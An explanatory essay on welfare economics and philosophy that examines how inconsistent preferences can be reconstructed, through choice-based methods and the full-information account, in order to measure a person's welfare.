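# Reconstructing preferences to measure welfare: the full-information and integrity accounts

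## Why inconsistent preferences are a problem for measuring welfare

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her. Moral philosophers need a theory of it, and economists and governments need at least a rough measure of it to tell whether a tax or a pension rule leaves people better off. According to one influential theory, a person's life goes better the more she gets of what she prefers. This theory is hard to apply when she prefers one thing in one setting and the opposite in another, and psychologists and economists have gathered a good deal of evidence that people often do. The full-information account and the integrity account are meant to solve this problem. Each derives a consistent set of preferences from a person's inconsistent ones and uses that set to measure her welfare.

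The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas "good" or "desired" can describe one thing alone. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental attitudes, but economists have mostly not followed him. On the ordinary understanding, a choice is only evidence of a preference, and that evidence can be misleading.

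Preferentialism is the view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, or of some suitable subset of them. Few philosophers count every preference, so most of the dispute is about which ones to count. As Hedoin (2015) points out in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, the view has dominated economics since the work of Vilfredo Pareto, John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor. Its two main rivals are hedonism and objective-list theories. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

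People are often drawn to preferentialism by the thought that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff calls this the internalist intuition in *Welfare Notions for Soft Paternalism* (2009). It would sound odd, for example, to insist that opera is good for a man who could never come to care about music, whatever he heard or learned. The intuition requires only the capacity to care, so a woman who has never heard of the cello may still benefit from taking it up. Preferentialism fits the intuition easily, because it holds that something adds to a person's welfare only if it satisfies her preferences. An objective list theory can clearly conflict with it. Hedonism is a less clear case, because hardly anyone is indifferent to her own pleasure, though an ascetic who thinks pleasure worthless would be a counterexample.

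### What consistency requires

Write x ≻ y for "she strictly prefers x to y". Three conditions matter for what follows.

- Asymmetry: if x ≻ y, then it is not the case that y ≻ x. Most writers on the logic of preference treat this as part of what the word means.
- Acyclicity: there is no chain of options x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ that leads back to its start with xₙ ≻ x₁.
- The weak axiom of revealed preference, which concerns choices: if she chooses x and rejects y from a menu that offers both, then she never chooses y from any menu that also offers x.

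The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. Her preferences violate acyclicity, and none of the stamps is best, because for each one there is another she prefers. Nor can anyone assign the stamps welfare numbers that match her preferences, because the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself.

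Now suppose she owns stamp A and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. A dealer gives her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging 10 cents each time. She made each trade because she preferred the result, even at that price. If satisfying a preference always raises welfare, she has gained three times, yet she has the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer. Philosophers call this the money pump and usually offer it as an argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. Critics reply that she might stop paying once she noticed the pattern. Stopping may well save her money, but someone trying to measure her welfare would still have no ranking of the three stamps.

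Many economists require transitivity, which is a stronger condition than acyclicity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. This requirement is contentious. Someone who takes her coffee without sugar may be unable to taste one extra grain. Given a row of a thousand cups, the first unsweetened and each of the others with one more grain than the cup before, she may be indifferent between each cup and the next but strictly prefer the first to the last. Her indifference is not transitive, but her strict preferences contain no loop, and she prefers no other cup to the unsweetened one. For a finite set of options, acyclicity is enough to guarantee that there is an option to which she prefers no other. If she starts with any option and keeps moving to one she prefers, she never returns to an option she has left, so she must eventually reach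 one to which she prefers nothing.

### Three policies, and a contradiction in each

Evidence that real preferences fail these conditions entered welfare policy through a debate about paternalism. Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003) defended policies that steer people towards options that make them better off while leaving them free to choose otherwise. *Regulation for Conservatives*, by Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), argued for "asymmetric" paternalism, which helps people who make mistakes and imposes almost no burden on fully rational people. Grüne-Yanoff groups these proposals as soft paternalism and uses three cases.

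The first example is a cafeteria whose director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put the dishes in some order. Suppose a customer takes fruit when the fruit comes first and cake when the cake comes first, with the same menu and prices on both days. Economists call position in the line a frame, a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but that the analyst assumes has no effect on their welfare. Given that assumption, the customer has chosen fruit over cake and cake over fruit from the same menu, which violates the weak axiom. If both choices express preferences, the customer prefers fruit to cake and cake to fruit. Sunstein and Thaler argue that the director can't avoid this problem by serving whatever customers would pick on their own, because where the order makes a large difference, customers' true preferences "do not formally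 exist".

The second case is a pension default. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed how its employees joined its 401(k) plan, an employer-sponsored retirement savings account. New employees had previously had to sign up, but after the change the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent. Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues put the rise at 48 percentage points among newly hired employees, presumably against a different comparison group, and at 11 points across the whole workforce fifteen months after the change. Sunstein and Thaler cite three more companies where enrolment six months after hiring rose by 50 to 67 points.

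Employees also tended to keep the default contribution rate and fund. The company had set a contribution of 3 per cent of pay, all of it invested in a money market fund (a low-risk, low-return investment). Only 1 per cent of employees hired before the change had chosen that combination themselves, while 61 per cent of those hired afterwards had it.

These figures compare two groups of employees, each observed under only one rule. But if the groups were alike, at least 37 in every 100 employees would join under the new rule and stay out under the old one. Their preference between saving and not saving depends on the default.

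It is harder to say whether such an employee has contradictory *preferences*. Madrian and Shea explain the result partly by inertia and partly by employees' taking the default as investment advice. Inertia need not involve any conflict of preference. Sunstein and Thaler describe a change in tax law that let their own university deduct parking fees from employees' pay before tax, a saving that every employee presumably wanted. They suspect that if the university had required a form, many professors, themselves included, would have left it in their offices and gone on paying more. Their preferences would still have been consistent. And if employees read the default as advice, the two rules gave them different information, so the rules differed in more than framing. The case for a real contradiction rests on Sunstein and Thaler's further claim that few households have the knowledge or the inclination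 to work out how much they ought to save. Employees may then have no settled preference about saving. That description fits an absent preference about as well as a contradictory one, but the problem for measuring welfare is much the same, since neither shows which outcome is better for the employee.

In the third case, a seller visits a customer at home and closes a sale, and the law gives the customer a few days to cancel. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) groups these cooling-off rules with the waiting periods that many jurisdictions impose before marriage, divorce or adoption, and some American states before a gun purchase, because all of them give people time to back out of a decision. The customer prefers the goods to her money while the seller is there, but two days later she prefers the money. This could be an ordinary change of mind, which involves no contradiction. But to treat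 the first decision as suspect, the law has to regard the seller's presence as a frame, and the customer then has two opposed preferences about a single purchase. Her preferences alone do not explain why the later one should prevail.

All three cases have the same form, x ≻ y together with y ≻ x, which is worse than the stamp collector's cycle. She still has a consistent preference between any two stamps, so if the shop runs out of C, we can say that A would serve her better than B. A direct contradiction involves only two options, and removing either leaves nothing to compare. Someone measuring the cafeteria customer's welfare therefore could not make even the simplest comparison, whether she was better off with the fruit or with the cake.

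### The soft paternalist's paradox

On Grüne-Yanoff's reading, soft paternalism differs from the older kind in its conception of a person's good. An old-fashioned paternalist could impose a diet because health is good for people, whatever they think of it. A soft paternalist accepts the internalist intuition and promises to improve people's lives in ways they themselves can care about, which normally means by their own preferences. Yet she wants to intervene because people choose one way under one frame and the opposite way under another. If she is right about what that evidence shows, their preferences conflict, and the cafeteria customer's preferences don't determine which outcome is better for him. The soft paternalist therefore can't use this evidence to justify her policy without losing the standard by which it was supposed to count as an improvement.

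The paradox does not apply to every nudge. In the parking case, the employees' preferences are clear, and the default only spares them some paperwork. It also does not apply to the chess novice, whom Sunstein and Thaler use as an example of someone who chooses badly and could do better with a few hints. The novice wants to win, so we can judge which of his moves were mistakes. The paradox arises in the cafeteria because the conflict there is about the aim itself.

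Sunstein and Thaler count a decision as a mistake if the person would have decided otherwise with complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and full self-control. This standard goes beyond anyone's actual preferences. Elsewhere in the article they take no position on what welfare is, which leaves open whether such hypothetical decisions still belong to the person whose welfare is in question.

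One could give up on preferences and measure something else, such as happiness. *Soft paternalism and subjective well-being* (2019) argues that soft paternalists neither respect preferences nor credibly make people better off, and that research on happiness could help them do the latter. In the cafeteria, a measure of happiness favours the fruit if it leaves the customer happier than the cake would. An objective list that includes health also favours the fruit. Grüne-Yanoff objects that such judgements no longer depend on what the customer is capable of caring about, so a planner who relies on them has dropped the commitment that made her paternalism soft. This objection does not refute hedonism or objective lists as theories of welfare, since a convinced hedonist can accept that her paternalism is traditional rather than soft.

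The economist Robert Sugden proposes a different solution, the opportunity criterion, which ranks situations by the options they leave open to a person. A larger set of options is at least as good for her as any smaller set it contains, whatever her preferences are and however often they change. Because the criterion does not rely on a consistent ranking, the behavioural evidence does not threaten it. It also gives the soft paternalist no grounds for choosing between these policies. Putting the fruit first leaves the customer the same options as putting the cake first, and the two pension rules also leave the same options, apart from trivial paperwork. The right to cancel lets people undo a sale but stops them from binding themselves at once, so neither set of options contains the other. Sugden can welcome these results, because he wants to protect people's freedom to choose and does not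 want to steer them. But the criterion does not measure how well the customer's life is going, and Grüne-Yanoff concludes that none of the usual alternatives resolves the conflict between the intuition and the evidence.

Preferentialists therefore need to derive a consistent set of welfare-relevant preferences from the inconsistent ones, a task called reconstruction. Some economists have proposed rules for doing this with choice data alone, but the full-information and integrity accounts draw on more than choices.

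The full-information account replaces a person's preferences with those she would have if she were fully informed and reasoned well. Henry Sidgwick sketched the idea in the nineteenth century, and Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton developed its modern forms in the 1970s and 1980s.

The integrity account starts from a person's actual preferences. Where some of them are inconsistent, it removes those with the weakest connections to the rest of what she wants (those low in "centrality"). Grüne-Yanoff proposed it under that name in 2009, and it resembles an account of the self and its desires that Robert Noggle published ten years earlier.

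## Methods that infer welfare from choices alone

Nobody would need to reconstruct a person's preferences if her choices, read carefully enough, already contained a consistent ranking. Several economists have proposed rules for finding one. To compare them, take a diner who eats a pudding when it stands next to the till and goes without when it stands at the far end of the room. A burnt pudding always stands beside the good one. She never takes it when the good one is there, though she will eat it if it is the only pudding left at the till. Her choices follow a single ranking in each frame:

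- Puddings at the till: good pudding ≻ burnt pudding ≻ nothing.
- Puddings far away: nothing ≻ good pudding ≻ burnt pudding.

### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use choices as the guide to welfare and make no claim about the preferences behind them. On their rule, x ranks above y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and whatever the frame. The diner never takes the burnt pudding when she could have the good one, so the good one ranks higher. But she takes the good pudding when it is at the till and goes without when it is far away. P* therefore does not rank the good pudding against no pudding, which is the comparison the cafeteria director cares about.

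P* never cycles, even when a person's choices do. Suppose that when a dealer offers the stamp collector two stamps at a time, she takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and that when he offers all three, she takes A. She never takes B when A is available, or C when B is available, so A P* B and B P* C. But C P* A does not hold, because she took A when all three were available. More generally, if P* had a cycle, every option in it would have another ranked above it, so she could choose nothing from that set, and Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something. This argument relies on her choice from the whole set, so an economist who had seen only her choices between pairs would still find a cycle.

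Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without overruling at least one choice. If a rule ranked going without the pudding above having it, for example, it would imply that the diner could have done better at the till, where she took the pudding but was free to take nothing. P* therefore appeals to anyone wary of paternalism, but under it no policy can count as improving on a choice she has made if the economist treats that choice as evidence of her welfare.

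A partial ranking can still be useful. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave each student in a second group a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. Students in both groups would end up with either a mug or some money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. If one student held both valuations, she would take the mug over $2 and $8 over the mug in either frame, so P* would rank those pairs. It would not rank the mug against $5, because her choice would depend on the frame.

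The more frames an economist includes, the fewer pairs of options P* can rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard suspect choices, a step they call pruning. A choice is suspect if the person misperceived the options because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, and nobody concludes that they wanted to take the risk. Evidence other than choices can help to identify such cases. Suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, his choice of x is the better guide to his welfare, because he may not have been able to read the written part when he chose y.

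This test may not support a director who wants the diner to eat less pudding. If she overlooks the pudding when it is at the far end of the room, her choice there is suspect, and removing that choice leaves pudding ranked above no pudding. If she notices the pudding in both places and knows what it is, the test removes neither choice.

Bernheim and Rangel consider other grounds for pruning and find problems with each. We could ask the diner which of her two choices she stands by, but her answer would be a third choice with its own frame, and we would have to justify giving it authority over the other two. A field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues also discuss, shows that this difficulty arises in practice. Workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. For any given delivery time, those who chose late in the afternoon, when most were presumably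 hungry, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. So even if we ask the diner a week ahead, away from the food, we still have to decide what time of day to ask.

Her more frequent choice is no better a guide, because its frequency depends on how often the director puts the pudding by the till, and she may judge best in a rare frame. Looking for a coherent set of choices and discarding the rest as anomalies doesn't work either, because her choices when the pudding is by the till are coherent on their own, and so are her choices when it is far away.

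### Theories of how the conflict arises

A bolder approach explains why the choices conflict and works backwards to a ranking. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a model in 2008 in which a person's choice depends on a menu A and a frame f. *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) assumes that the person has one underlying ranking, which reflects her welfare, and that irrelevant details distort it. The economist makes a conjecture about the distortion and looks for every underlying ranking that could have produced all the observed choices.

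In their main example, a man chooses among a, b and c, which he always inspects in alphabetical order. On Mondays he takes c when he can and otherwise a. On Fridays he takes a when he can and otherwise c. P* doesn't rank a against c. But suppose he is satisficing, taking the first option that is good enough and, if none is, going back to the best of them. Then he must prefer c to a, because on Mondays he finds a not good enough and passes over it to take c. On Fridays his standards are lower, and he takes a because he comes to it first.

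A conjecture about how someone makes mistakes can even imply that her true ranking of two options is the opposite of the one she consistently reports. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who reports the ranking c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. She puts b above a both times. Suppose that whenever she mistakenly reverses two options, she also reverses the order of everything between them. Then only two true rankings could have produced both reports: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Both put a above b. If the first is her true ranking, she swapped a and b on the first occasion and reversed the whole order on the second, so both mistakes put b above a.

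Satisficing would also explain the diner's behaviour, if she comes to the pudding first when it is at the till and to the exit first when the pudding is far away. But it explains both choices only if pudding and no pudding are each good enough for her. If only one were good enough, or if neither were and she went back for the better one, she would choose the same way in both frames. So even if she is satisficing, we can't tell from her choices which option she prefers.

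Other conjectures do yield a preference, but different conjectures yield different preferences. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed that people apply several criteria in a fixed order, first eliminating some options and then choosing among the rest. Perhaps the diner first rules out anything that requires a long walk and then goes by taste, which favours pudding. The first criterion eliminates the pudding when it is far away but not when it is at the till, so she takes it only at the till. Or perhaps a treat within reach first stops her from considering going without, and she goes by health, which favours going without, only when no treat is within reach. Both accounts reproduce all her choices. If her final criterion reveals what is good for her, she is better off with pudding on the first account and without it on the second. Both accounts also treat the nearby pudding and the distant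 one as different options to explain her choices, but the economist must treat them as the same option when he measures her welfare.

Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler instead asked how many rankings are needed to explain a person's choices, if each choice has to be best according to at least one of them. They studied choices that vary with the menu, but the idea also applies to choices that vary with the frame. The diner's choices require two rankings. That number measures how inconsistent she is, but it does not show which ranking matters for her welfare. The method also rules out very little, because any choices can be explained by giving each option a ranking that puts it first.

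Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman treat a person's choices as the result of a vote among conflicting considerations with different weights. Appetite might outweigh health when the pudding is near and be outweighed when it is far away. They count one option as better for her only if every ranking that could have produced her choices places it higher. Appetite and health may both rank the good pudding above the burnt one, but they disagree about whether to have pudding at all. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this approach can depart from standard welfare economics even when a person's choices are perfectly consistent, because conflicting considerations can also produce consistent choices.

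We could drop unanimity and look for a compromise. Suppose a whole pudding scores 10 for appetite, half a pudding 7 and none 0, while for health the scores are 0, 7 and 10. With equal weights, half a pudding is best, with a total of 14 against 10 for each of the others. But we can't infer the scores or the weights from the diner's choices, and she might never choose the half in either frame when all three portions are on offer.

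Grüne-Yanoff concludes that every method of this kind leaves the conflict unresolved, splits the difference (half a pudding) or relies on a criterion from outside the person's choices. A symmetry argument shows that he is right about the diner. If we set the burnt pudding aside, she chooses pudding over nothing in one frame and nothing over pudding in the other. Swapping the names of the two frames and also the names of the two options leaves these data unchanged. A rule that favours no frame and no option in advance therefore can't rank either option above the other.

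The verdict is less damaging where the data are richer, as with the mug, whose value P* can at least place between two prices. Some outside criteria are also less objectionable than others. An economist can use the fact that the diner could not see the pudding without taking a view on what she ought to eat, because it is a fact about her eyesight or the room. No such independent fact supports choosing either taste or health as her final criterion.

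### Mistakes without true preferences

Pruning needs a definition of a mistake, and the usual one is circular. Economists define mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, and they infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. In 2016 Bernheim tried to define mistakes without mentioning true preferences, which he thinks probably don't exist. On his view, a person weighs the different aspects of her experience only when she has to choose or answer a question, rather than keeping an overall ranking in her head. The weights may depend on the context.

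Bernheim's definition of a mistake relies on a distinction between direct judgements, which concern outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, and indirect judgements, which concern the means to those outcomes. In his example, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, and she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Only her indirect judgement, about the boxes, is wrong. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person has misunderstood what her options lead to, given the information available to her, and would have chosen differently had she understood. The test compares her choice with a better-informed one, so it doesn't need to refer to a true preference.

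This avoids the circularity but leaves many conflicts between choices unresolved, as Bernheim accepts. When different frames lead a person to value an object at $3 and at $5, and neither choice rests on a misunderstanding, he would conclude only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Similarly, if the diner understands what the pudding is and what it will do to her, neither of her choices is a mistake, so the method can't determine which is better for her, the one question the director has to answer.

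She may well not understand it. Bernheim allows that every choice between goods is indirect if people ultimately care about states of mind, but he thinks someone familiar enough with apples and pears can still choose correctly between them. The diner learns how a pudding tastes by eating it, but she learns very little about what a pudding a day will do to her health over twenty years. If she underestimates the effect, both her choices may rest on a misunderstanding, as may many other choices about food and drink. In such cases Bernheim would use other evidence, including what people report about their own well-being, to predict what a correctly informed person would choose, so the economist no longer relies on the diner's actual choices.

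### The rational agent inside the person

The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to remove error and distortion from people's preferences before using them to measure welfare "preference purification". Infante and colleagues object that purification presupposes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that gives it bad information and distorts its decisions. Economists who purify preferences try to work out what this agent wants, but they offer no psychological account of how it reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.

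Infante and colleagues illustrate this with an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent in the cafeteria. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. Sunstein and Thaler attribute bad decisions to a lack of these capacities. SuperReasoner knows everything about how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Like Joe, he feels drawn to the more prominent dish, but he could resist if he had a reason to.

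It isn't obvious that SuperReasoner has a preference between cake and fruit that is independent of how they are displayed. To form one, he would have to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that reasoning must settle this question. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning when he takes the cake because it is in front. Requiring a rational agent to have a complete ranking would force him to invent a preference between the two, which would not be one that was already hidden in Joe.

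Infante and colleagues discuss how the statistician Leonard Savage, who had laid down axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, revised one of his own preferences. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate his axioms. He redescribed all the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that each choice came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had consulted a third preference and trusted it over the other two. He was entitled to do so, but another careful person might have trusted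 a different one, and nothing in the story shows that the revised preference had been Savage's all along.

Hausman denies that his view requires an inner rational agent, and two parts of the view support him. First, he does not hold that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options, so he need not attribute a complete ranking to anyone. Second, he rejects preferentialism, the view that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare, and holds that preferences matter to economists as evidence of what benefits people. One can distrust the evidence of an overconfident or inattentive person without supposing that she has an inner rational agent, much as one can distrust a witness who wasn't wearing his glasses. But if purified preferences can have gaps, purification may not produce a ranking of cake and fruit. A preferentialist also can't use the second part of the defence, since for him preferences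 are not evidence of anything further.

Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. When households pay more than they need to for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing, it is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less. Their objection applies where options can't be ranked objectively in this way. It is strongest against Rubinstein and Salant, who assume an underlying ranking from the start, and much weaker against P*, which ranks options only where a person's choices agree. Sugden has since raised the same objection against what he calls the New Consensus in behavioural welfare economics. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) regards it as a powerful critique of most attempts to measure welfare without paternalism.

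### Which assumption to give up

Three value assumptions matter most in sorting these methods. Under normative individualism, x can be better for a person than y only if she chooses x over y in some context, and it must be better if she does so in every context. Normative context-independence requires her welfare ranking to be the same in every context. Consumer sovereignty requires the ranking in each context to match what she chooses there.

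Standard welfare economics could hold individualism, consumer sovereignty and context-independence together because it assumed that choices do not vary with the frame. When choices do vary, consumer sovereignty and context-independence are incompatible. Consumer sovereignty implies that the diner is better off with the pudding when it is near and without it when it is far away. Individualism permits either verdict, but context-independence rules out one of them.

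Sugden ranks situations by the opportunities they offer, which keeps sovereignty but gives up a stable ranking. Rubinstein and Salant give up sovereignty to keep a stable ranking. In the example where a is ranked above b, they also give up individualism, because the person put b first every time. Bernheim and Rangel keep all three by making welfare judgments only where choices do not conflict.

In 2026 two economists proposed a weaker requirement than sovereignty, which they called consumer autonomy. Under it, we may defer to a choice only if the person knows about every feature of the context that influences her choice but doesn't affect her welfare. If the diner doesn't know that the pudding's position affects her choice, we can't automatically defer to either of her choices. The person must also accept being influenced in that way, because an addict may know exactly what drives him and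 wish that it didn't.

Under this proposal, the director should post a notice about how placement affects what people take, and stop trying to infer a hidden preference between pudding and nothing. This policy is modest and sensible, but the diner might read the notice, not mind the effect, and still take the pudding only when it is near. Her choices would then be autonomous but still conflict, so a preferentialist who wanted to know which outcome was better for her would need to look beyond them to her reasons for choosing and the other things she wants.

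## How the full-information account rebuilds preferences

The full-information account starts from what a person believed when she formed her preferences. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) illustrates the procedure with Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He would much rather have it than water. To find out which would be better for him, we first correct his false beliefs. Suppose he expects the milk to settle his stomach, when in fact it is hard to digest and would upset him more. Then we add the facts he lacks: he is dehydrated, as tourists often are without being able to tell, and clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness.

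Lonnie also has to appreciate these facts vividly, because a person can know tonight that he will feel worse tomorrow and still be unmoved. He also has to reason well. He wants to recover, and water will help but milk will not, so he comes to prefer water even though he finds it distasteful. We then use this preference instead of the old one to measure his welfare. On this account, bringing him the milk would satisfy his actual preference but leave him worse off.

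Lonnie's wish to feel better is his own, and it survives all the corrections. Preferentialists like the account because nobody has to declare that health is good for him whatever he wants. But the philosophers and economists who developed it disagree about how much the informed person must know, what it takes to appreciate a fact, and whether to ask what he wants or what he would advise.

### From Sidgwick's forecast to Harsanyi's true preferences

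Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, considers a man who drinks champagne although he knows it will disagree with him. He foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they move him less than the pleasure does. People also get what they wanted and find it disappointing. Sidgwick therefore identifies the desirable with what a person would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. The person must also suppose that he could get it, because a prudent man stops longing for perfect health when it is out of reach but doesn't think it any less good.

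Sidgwick asks what the man would want now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick rejects the test of whether the man has regrets afterwards, because some ways of living change what people want. Someone might live until his death as a "contented pig" and regret nothing, when he could have been something better.

Sidgwick thought it somewhat paradoxical to claim that people mean anything as elaborate as this definition when they talk about a man's good, though he allowed that it made their vaguer meaning precise. The definition also has the attraction of referring only to facts, some of them hypothetical, about what someone would desire. But Sidgwick thought it closer to common sense to give reason authority, and to define a person's ultimate good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and only his own existence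 were at stake. The choice between these definitions matters a great deal for someone with contradictory preferences, since her desires could be fully informed without being in harmony.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), replaced Sidgwick's perfect imagination with a psychological process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate moments, to see which of her desires survive. Nobody tells her what to value during this process, which Brandt summarized as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). For example, a woman whose parents punished her for playing may still feel uneasy whenever she relaxes. Each time she is about to turn down a game, she reminds herself that nobody is going to punish her now. Brandt counts her aversion as irrational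 if it eventually fades, but not if it never does.

If a desire were irrational whenever repeated exposure to the facts could conceivably weaken it, nearly every liking that people acquire through conditioning would be irrational. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only so far as such exposure "would actually diminish it". Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, answers that there is no distinction here, because what would happen in a therapy that nobody undergoes is just as hypothetical as what could happen. Piper is right that both are hypothetical, but they still differ. A glass dropped on a stone floor could conceivably bounce, but it would break. Brandt can keep his distinction, though this lets a desire pass the test merely because it is hard to change.

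Murphy (1999) points out that Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, whereas Brandt requires only established facts. A smoker's desire for cigarettes in 1900 might have survived Brandt's therapy, because nobody had yet established that smoking causes lung cancer, but it would have been less likely to survive full information.

John Harsanyi brought the idea into welfare economics. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), he contrasts a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, with her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he writes of actual and informed preferences instead. For example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks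 it is the best treatment. B would do almost nothing for him, but medicine A would work. His actual preference is for B, and his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi argues that economists should use informed preferences to define a person's utility function, the numbers that represent how well off he is under each option.

The same facts can lead different people to different informed preferences. A drug addict may conclude after reflection that he would be better off without the drug. If he seems serious, for instance by seeking medical help, Harsanyi accepts this as his informed preference even if he keeps giving in to the urge. A patient in the last stages of a painful disease may reflect just as carefully and decide to stay on painkillers. Freud, in the same position, refused them because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi would accept either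 decision if it was the patient's own considered judgement.

Harsanyi also requires that the preferences be genuine, a condition separate from information. He excludes a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again, and the preferences of people who have talked themselves into liking whatever is fashionable. The hand-washer may know that his hands are clean, so to exclude his preference Harsanyi has to judge which of the man's wants are really his. He offers only the remark that "at a deeper level" the compulsion goes against the man's true preferences.

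### Why Railton asks for advice

Sidgwick, Brandt and Harsanyi all ask what a person would want if informed. Railton saw that the answer may be of little use to the person who is uninformed. He calls the actual person A. A+ is the person A would become with complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. A+ presumably wants no more information, because he already has it all. If A's good were whatever A+ wants for himself, A could never benefit from learning something. On this view, Lonnie would not benefit from seeing a doctor, because the fully informed Lonnie already knows the diagnosis.

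Railton therefore asks what A+ would want A to want, or at least to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The informed Lonnie can recommend that the actual Lonnie see a doctor, even though he doesn't need one himself. Murphy notes that Railton is the only one of these writers to rely on second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire.

Asking for advice does not solve the whole problem because, as Railton concedes, A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own situation aside when he thinks about A's. Giving someone enough knowledge to advise his former self may change him in ways that distort the advice. Railton compares this to measuring ordinary preferences, where just getting people to reflect on what they prefer can alter the answer, and concludes that we should be cautious.

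He also holds that water is good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances and the effects of various drinks, not because of the adviser's wishes. The same facts explain the advice. The informed Lonnie's advice indicates what is good for him, much as a thermometer indicates that a room is warm without heating it. A doctor who understands dehydration can thus know what is good for Lonnie without imagining an omniscient version of him.

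### One correction after another

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, presents a series of cases in which each correction seems to require another, which raises the question of how far the corrections should go.

Noggle begins with someone who wants a wrench only because he thinks it will do a job that it won't do. Getting the wrench doesn't improve his situation, so we should disregard desires that rest on false beliefs. Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly believes that she is allergic to cats. Her false belief keeps her from having a desire, and since a cat would apparently make her life better, we have to count that missing desire as well as disregard mistaken ones. Dave is an unhappy loner who has no false beliefs about cats, but it has never occurred to him that one might be good company. He can miss out through ignorance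 just as Cathy does through error, so we have to supply missing facts as well as correct false beliefs. This leads Noggle to the full-information account.

A man may believe his friends when they truthfully tell him that opera would enrich his life, yet have no wish to go because he has never experienced any. Some tastes also take training, so even a few evenings at the opera might not be enough. Another man may be too shy to enjoy stand-up comedy, however much he learns about it, though he would find it immensely rewarding if he overcame his shyness. If we correct for Dave's ignorance and the first man's inexperience, we need a reason not to correct for shyness too.

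Noggle's difficulty with this last step is that character has no standard of correctness like truth, which we can apply to beliefs without knowing anything about welfare. If Noggle became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy for an MBA. To decide which change would be an improvement, we would already have to know which life was better for him, which is what the theory was supposed to determine. The only neutral option seems to be to include every character he might develop. The standard then becomes an "ideal observer" who considers all his options from the standpoint of every personality, education and ideology he could come to have, including those of a monk and a neo-Nazi. Noggle suggests that this observer's strongest preferences would determine his welfare. He credits the philosopher Connie Rosati with much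 of this argument, and both doubt that the wants of such a remote being could matter to the actual person.

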